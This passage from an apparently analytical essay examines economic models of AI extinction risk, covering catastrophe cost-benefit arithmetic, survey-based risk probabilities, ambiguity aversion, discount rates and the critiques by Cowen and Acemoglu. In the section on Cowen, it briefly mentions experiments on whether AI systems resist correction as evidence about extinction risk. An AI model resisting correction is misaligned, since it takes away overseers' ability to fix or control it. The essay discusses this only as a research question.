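Only the product $qV$ matters, so a tenfold error in either the probability $q$ or the value of survival $V$ changes the result by the same factor. Weitzman hoped for accuracy within a factor of ten at best. This sensitivity explains most of the difference between the small risks that Growiec and Prettner would accept and the much larger ones in Jones's models.

Data on how people value small risks to their own lives cannot determine the right $V$. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, expect that people facing a high probability of death would pay much more to avoid it than the value of a statistical life suggests. They also note that multiplying this value by a country's population can easily give a total larger than everything the country will produce in the next 40 years.

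Economic models of AI risk can treat extinction as the largest possible loss, unless some outcomes are worse than extinction. In that case, the tail of the loss distribution extends further, and the worst-case loss is again hard to bound.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen risks perhaps comparable to climate change, though he felt climate was the most critical. He was less worried about asteroids, because astronomers know a lot about orbits and past collisions, and about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already gone through natural selection. By those standards, advanced AI should cause more concern than either, because there is no record of past cases and no natural process has tested anything like it.

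### Several catastrophes at once

A society that pays to avert one catastrophe has less to spend on the others. Martin and Pindyck illustrate this with two disasters that are certain to happen at a future date unless someone prevents them. Each would halve consumption at that date, and preventing each one costs 35 percent of consumption both today and at that date. With $\gamma$ at 2, welfare is the sum of $-1/c$ over the two dates, where $c$ is consumption.

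| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of the two disasters passes a cost-benefit test when considered separately, because people would give up 40 percent of consumption to prevent it, which is more than prevention costs. Yet the best choice is to prevent only one. After paying to prevent the first, people would give up only 33 percent of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than it costs.

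The general rule uses measures of utility. If $w_i$ is the share of consumption that preventing disaster $i$ is worth and $\tau_i$ the share it costs, let

$$B_i = (1-w_i)^{1-\gamma}-1, \qquad K_i = (1-\tau_i)^{1-\gamma}-1 .$$

The benefits $B_i$ of preventing several disasters add up, but the costs multiply, as $(1+K_1)(1+K_2)\cdots$. A society that is already preventing the first disaster should prevent the second only if $B_2/K_2$ is greater than $1+B_1$. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with $\gamma = 3$, preventing the first disaster is worth 60 percent of consumption. Preventing the second is worth 20 percent and costs 10 percent. The society should not prevent the second disaster, even though doing so is worth twice its cost, because $B_2/K_2$ is 2.4 and would have to exceed 6.25.

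Small disasters can add up to the same problem. If preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, society should prevent 17 of them when $\gamma$ is 2 but only six when it is 4. Starting with the worst disaster is not always right either. Martin and Pindyck describe three disasters where preventing the first is by far the best single project, but the best overall plan is to prevent only the other two.

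For AI, this matters only if the policy is expensive. Spending a fraction of 1 percent of GDP on safety hardly affects what society can afford elsewhere, but giving up a tenth or a quarter of consumption would compete directly with efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war.

Extinction also differs from the disasters in these examples, which people survive and which can happen again. If there are two independent extinction risks of 10 percent each, the chance of surviving both is 81 percent. Removing either risk raises that chance by 9 points, and removing both raises it by 19, which is more than the two separate gains combined. This is because surviving one danger is worth more if the other will not kill everyone anyway. Costs still multiply, so a full plan would require weighing the two effects against each other.

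### Where the probabilities come from

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count, so published estimates come from asking people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of computer scientists in a 2023 survey thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome such as human extinction.

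The answers varied with the wording of the question, but they differed more between groups. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent, about an eighth as much.

Breaking the danger into steps, as Growiec and Prettner do, shows where people disagree but does not supply the missing data. Small differences at each step also compound. With five steps, someone who gives each a 60 percent chance estimates a total risk more than seven times as high as someone who gives each 40 percent.

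Surveying more AI researchers who have read the same arguments adds much less information than collecting more independent observations, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. In climate economics, Nordhaus criticised Weitzman for averaging the extreme values of separate studies instead of pooling their evidence. He shows that if one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their margins of error gives a result about 18 times too large. Pooling works because each observation adds independent information.

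The sceptic is therefore right that the figures do not come from observed frequencies or a tested model. But treating the risk as zero would also be a guess, and a very confident one. Weitzman rejected the idea that "when probabilities are small and imprecise, then they should be set precisely to 0".

### Acting on doubtful probabilities

Standard decision theory treats a probability as a degree of belief, so it can be applied without data on how often an event occurs. Under the theory, people should choose the action with the highest expected utility given their beliefs. When the event either happens or does not, only their average estimate of its probability matters. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent should act as if it were 5.05 percent, an average that comes almost entirely from the higher estimate.

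Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One way to model this is to judge each policy by the least favourable plausible probability. Weitzman suggests that this extra principle may be unnecessary, since ordinary expected utility already makes people very averse to disasters of unknown size. His point does not apply to a single yes-or-no risk of extinction, because expected utility then depends only on the average of the possible probabilities, not on how uncertain they are.

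A third approach looks for policies that do well under many assumptions. The table compares two hypothetical policies, valuing each life at $10 million. A small safety programme costs $300 a person and removes 5% of the risk. A drastic slowdown of AI costs $85,000 a person, about a year's GDP, and removes half of it.

| Chance of extinction | Net benefit of the small programme, per person | Net benefit of the slowdown, per person |
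|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | −$80,000 |
| 1% | $4,700 | −$35,000 |
| 10% | $49,700 | $415,000 |

If the three probabilities are equally likely, the slowdown has the higher expected benefit, at $100,000 a person compared with $18,200 for the small programme. An ambiguity-averse planner who prepares for the 10 percent case also chooses the slowdown. Only the small programme is worthwhile in every row, so a planner who wants to avoid a costly mistake would start there and do more if the evidence pointed to a higher risk.

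All of these methods require judgement. The slowdown looks good partly because valuing every life at a flat $10 million overstates what people could pay to remove large risks. The small programme would lose money in the first row if it removed only a hundredth of the risk. The ambiguity-averse planner has to decide which possibilities are plausible, and might reject the slowdown after considering that a less careful country could take the lead. The case for robust policies is strongest for measures that would be useful even if AI never threatened extinction, such as better protection against cyber attacks and engineered diseases.

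### The discount rate and future people

Even people who agree on the probability can disagree about how much the future is worth. The next table shows the value of removing a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction, using Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life. It assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, that the population otherwise stays constant forever, and that future lives are as good as present ones.

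| Annual discount on future well-being | Counting only people alive today | Counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $58,000 | $83,000 |
| 1% | $82,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | $98,000 | $2.5 million |

All amounts are per person alive today. Lowering the discount rate and counting future people each have a much larger effect when combined with the other. Lowering the rate from 3 to 0.1 percent raises the value by about 70 percent if only living people count, but thirtyfold if future people count too. Counting future people raises the value by less than half at a 3 percent rate, but multiplies it by 25 at 0.1 percent.

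Economists have argued about discounting for decades, most fiercely over the Stern Review, a 2007 British report on climate change. Nordhaus complained that its discount rate was far below the market return on capital. *The Nordhaus Racket*, a hostile account of his views, gives the two rates as 1.4 percent for Stern and 6 percent for Nordhaus. A million dollars of damage 100 years from now is worth about $249,000 today at 1.4 percent, and about $2,900 at 6 percent.

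Economists who discount at market rates argue that money spent on prevention could have earned a return elsewhere, and that interest rates show how people actually weigh the present against the future. Critics answer that future generations have no say in today's markets. *Discounting Nordhaus* adds that using market returns amounts to giving a social planner the preferences of the people who own capital.

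Part of this dispute does not apply to extinction. Market rates partly reflect expected growth in consumption, but extinction destroys well-being itself, so the relevant rate is the discount on well-being, which Stern put close to zero. A small positive rate is easy to defend as an allowance for other disasters that might end humanity first, but 3 percent is harder to defend this way because it would imply that humanity has only a 5 percent chance of surviving the next century.

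Whether to count future people is a question in population ethics. On one view, an act is bad only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad because of the deaths it involves. This fits the common belief that nobody has a duty to have children for the children's own sake. But it implies that if everyone agreed to be the last generation, the only loss would be any harm to those people themselves. The total view adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, which makes extinction far worse. Its best-known difficulty is that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller, happier one.

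In the 2019 paper, Martin and Pindyck write that they know of no consensus on the social value of more or fewer people. They consider a compromise, in which a life adds value only above some minimum level of consumption, but see no obvious way to choose that level. Their own model also shows how easily an ethical judgement can go unnoticed in a formula. With $\gamma$ above one and no constant in the utility function, everyone's utility is negative, so each additional person lowers total welfare. Taken literally, the model would then imply that a pandemic is an improvement, so Martin and Pindyck have to treat deaths separately. In Jones's models, by contrast, additional people raise welfare. Anyone who rejects that judgement also has reason to reject those models' conclusion that very high risks are worth taking in return for longer lives.

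### Economists who would not start with extinction

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained in 2023 that people who fear extinction from AI had not produced a formal model that others could examine and test. He pointed out that epidemiologists and climate scientists publish their models and compare them with data. He also doubts that anyone can foresee the long-run effects of a radical new technology well enough to reason their way to a particular disaster.

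Economists have since met half of Cowen's demand. Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner all set out their assumptions in equations that others can check. But their models take the probability of extinction, or the function that produces it, as an input, so they show how much a given risk matters but not how AI would kill everyone or how likely that is. Cowen's objection therefore still applies to the probability of extinction, the number that matters most. Experiments on whether AI systems resist correction could provide evidence on one of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities, although today's systems may be a poor guide to much more capable ones.

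Cowen's demand for an explicit mechanism is also a reasonable way to choose which catastrophes to prevent, since people can imagine any number of them and Martin and Pindyck's results show that a society cannot afford to prevent them all. But the lack of a mechanism is a poor reason to dismiss the risks of advanced AI, because nobody has a tested model that shows it to be safe either. Cowen himself signed the July 2026 statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and anyone who accepts that has reason to pay for better evidence about the dangers.

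Acemoglu wants governments to give priority to the harms that AI could cause on its present course. In a 2021 essay he warned of excessive automation, lost privacy, weaker competition and damage to political debate. In 2026 he again criticised the industry for trying to displace people from meaningful work. He also considers catastrophe in his model with Lensman.

Ranking AI's present harms above extinction risk assumes that the risk is very small. If present harms cost 1 percent of GDP a year, each American loses about $850 a year. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of extinction costs each American $1,000 a year. Present harms are therefore larger only if the annual risk is below about 1 in 12,000, and most surveyed AI researchers' answers imply a much higher risk for this century. The better argument for Acemoglu's priorities is that governments know more about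 how to reduce present harms. Competition law and privacy rules already exist, whereas nobody can say how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of extinction.

The two concerns may also share a cause. O'Neill and colleagues, who want economies to stop pursuing growth for its own sake, argue that competition, profit and speed push AI companies away from safety as well as from fairness and sustainability. One can accept that explanation without sharing their view of growth. Mandatory testing and liability for damage would address some of the harms that worry Acemoglu and might also make a catastrophe less likely, so the case for them does not depend on an exact probability of extinction.
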